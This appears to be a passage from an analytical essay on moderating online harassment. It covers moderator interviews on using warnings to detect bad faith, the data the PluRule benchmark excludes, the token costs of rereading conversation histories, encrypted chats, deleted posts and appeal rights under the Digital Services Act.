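Human moderators can also use a person's response to a warning as evidence. Heitmayer (2026), in *Norm repair as an extension to the deliberative dialogue model*, reports on interviews with 32 Reddit moderators who together oversee 123 communities. The moderators valued civility and reasoned argument, but gave less weight to treating everyone equally. Their priority was to exclude people acting in "bad faith", meaning those who repeatedly refuse to make amends after breaking a norm.

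Goddard's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Assessing the quality of online dialogue*, also uses interviews with Reddit moderators. Goddard found that the moderators cared less about a breach than about the intention behind it. They used warnings to find out the intention and to give people a chance to correct themselves.

A hypothetical example shows why this can work. Suppose a classifier flags 100 people, of whom 10 are acting in bad faith. After a warning, 70% of those 10 carry on, but only 10% of the other 90 do. That leaves 7 people in bad faith and 9 others, raising the share in bad faith from 10% to 44%. If these 16 people respond to a second warning at the same rates, the share rises to about 84%. In practice the second warning would probably be less informative, because someone who misunderstood the first may misunderstand the next.

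Maya's request to be left alone serves much the same purpose. A moderator may never find out what "nice jumper" meant, but can see that her classmates continued after she asked them to stop.

PluRule leaves out most of this evidence. It excludes threads that contain a moderator's comment, to avoid exchanges between moderators and users, and it excludes comments that users edited to comply after a moderator intervened. These exclusions are sensible for a test of which rule a comment breaks, but they remove both the people who argued with a warning and the people who corrected themselves. The benchmark therefore can't test whether a model would treat the two differently.

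The moderators' approach has its own drawbacks. The target may receive more abuse while a moderator waits to see whether a warning works, and a careful bully can apologise and switch to subtler remarks. Judging people by their supposed intentions also allows favouritism. The interviews rely on moderators' own accounts of what they do. Methods available to a volunteer who knows a community's regulars may not work across a platform with billions of users.

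### The cost of reading long histories

A system that rereads the whole conversation after every new message has to process far more text than one that scores each message once. If a conversation has n messages of L tokens each, it reads

L(1 + 2 + ... + n) = L·n(n + 1)/2

tokens in total. For 64 messages of 20 tokens, that is 41,600 tokens instead of 1,280. Storing the results of earlier processing can reduce the work, but even one reading of a long history adds up. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. Adding 2,000 tokens of history to each would mean processing another trillion tokens a day.

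Rereading after every fifth message, as the firestorm detector does, would cut the 41,600 tokens to 7,800. Imran and colleagues' GitHub forecaster first condenses the thread into a summary. A summary takes fewer tokens to reuse, but it may leave out a detail that matters, such as a third mention of the same jumper.

Huang and colleagues recommend combining lightweight classifiers, language models and human review. This saves money if the classifier passes on only the doubtful cases. But if it scores messages one at a time, it will dismiss all eight messages in Maya's case, and the language model will not process them together. For harassment of this kind, a report from the target or a request to stop would be a better trigger for reviewing the whole conversation.

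Human review is also expensive. *Algorithmic Gatekeepers*, from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, describes it as vital for understanding context but costly, hard to scale and often psychologically harmful. Even at a minute per thread, the hurried pace of the crowd-workers who labelled tweets for five criteria, reviewers would need about 170 hours to read 10,000 flagged threads.

### Encrypted chats and deleted posts

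In an end-to-end encrypted chat, only the members' devices can decrypt the messages, so a classifier on the platform's servers cannot analyze them. The platform could run a classifier on users' phones, but this would extend the surveillance problem to private conversations. It could also rely on members to report abuse and send copies of the messages. The design of the report button then determines how much context a moderator gets. If it sends only one message, the moderator has to judge that message without the rest of the conversation. Sending the whole week's messages would reveal the pattern, but it would also expose everything that uninvolved members had written.

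Deleted posts leave gaps even in public threads. Kachwala and colleagues reconstructed 378,334 Reddit comment trees but could make only 16,289 test pairs from them, or 4.3%. They attribute most of the failures to deleted or removed content and deleted accounts. The remaining discussions are therefore unusually complete, and a model that does well on them may do worse when part of a conversation is missing.

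Deletion can also mislead a moderator about who started a quarrel. If a bully taunts someone, waits for an angry answer and then deletes the taunt, the thread shows only the victim's outburst. A platform that keeps deleted posts could show a reviewer the original order of events. But it would also be storing messages that people withdrew for legitimate reasons, so it would need strict limits on who could read them and for how long.

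### Who can appeal

Anyone a platform penalises needs a way to appeal, especially if a model mistook retaliation for an attack. So does a target whose report the platform rejected, because a decision not to act can also be wrong. In the EU, Article 20 of the Digital Services Act requires most online platforms to hear complaints from both, and forbids them to decide those complaints by automated means alone. ECNL (2025) points out that, under UN principles and OECD guidance, companies should enable people harmed by their systems to obtain a remedy.

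Appeals are harder to handle when the decision was based on a conversation rather than a single post. The reviewer needs the messages the model received, including any since deleted. The sender needs to know that the problem was, say, eight messages over a week, because each will look defensible on its own. But a full explanation could reveal what the target reported in confidence, or quote other people's private messages.

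Mazzoni and Failla suggest that platforms should judge their confidence thresholds partly by the outcomes of appeals. This works only if targets of harassment can appeal too. If only penalised senders can appeal, the platform will learn about its false alarms but not about the harassment it missed, and each adjustment will make it less likely to act.
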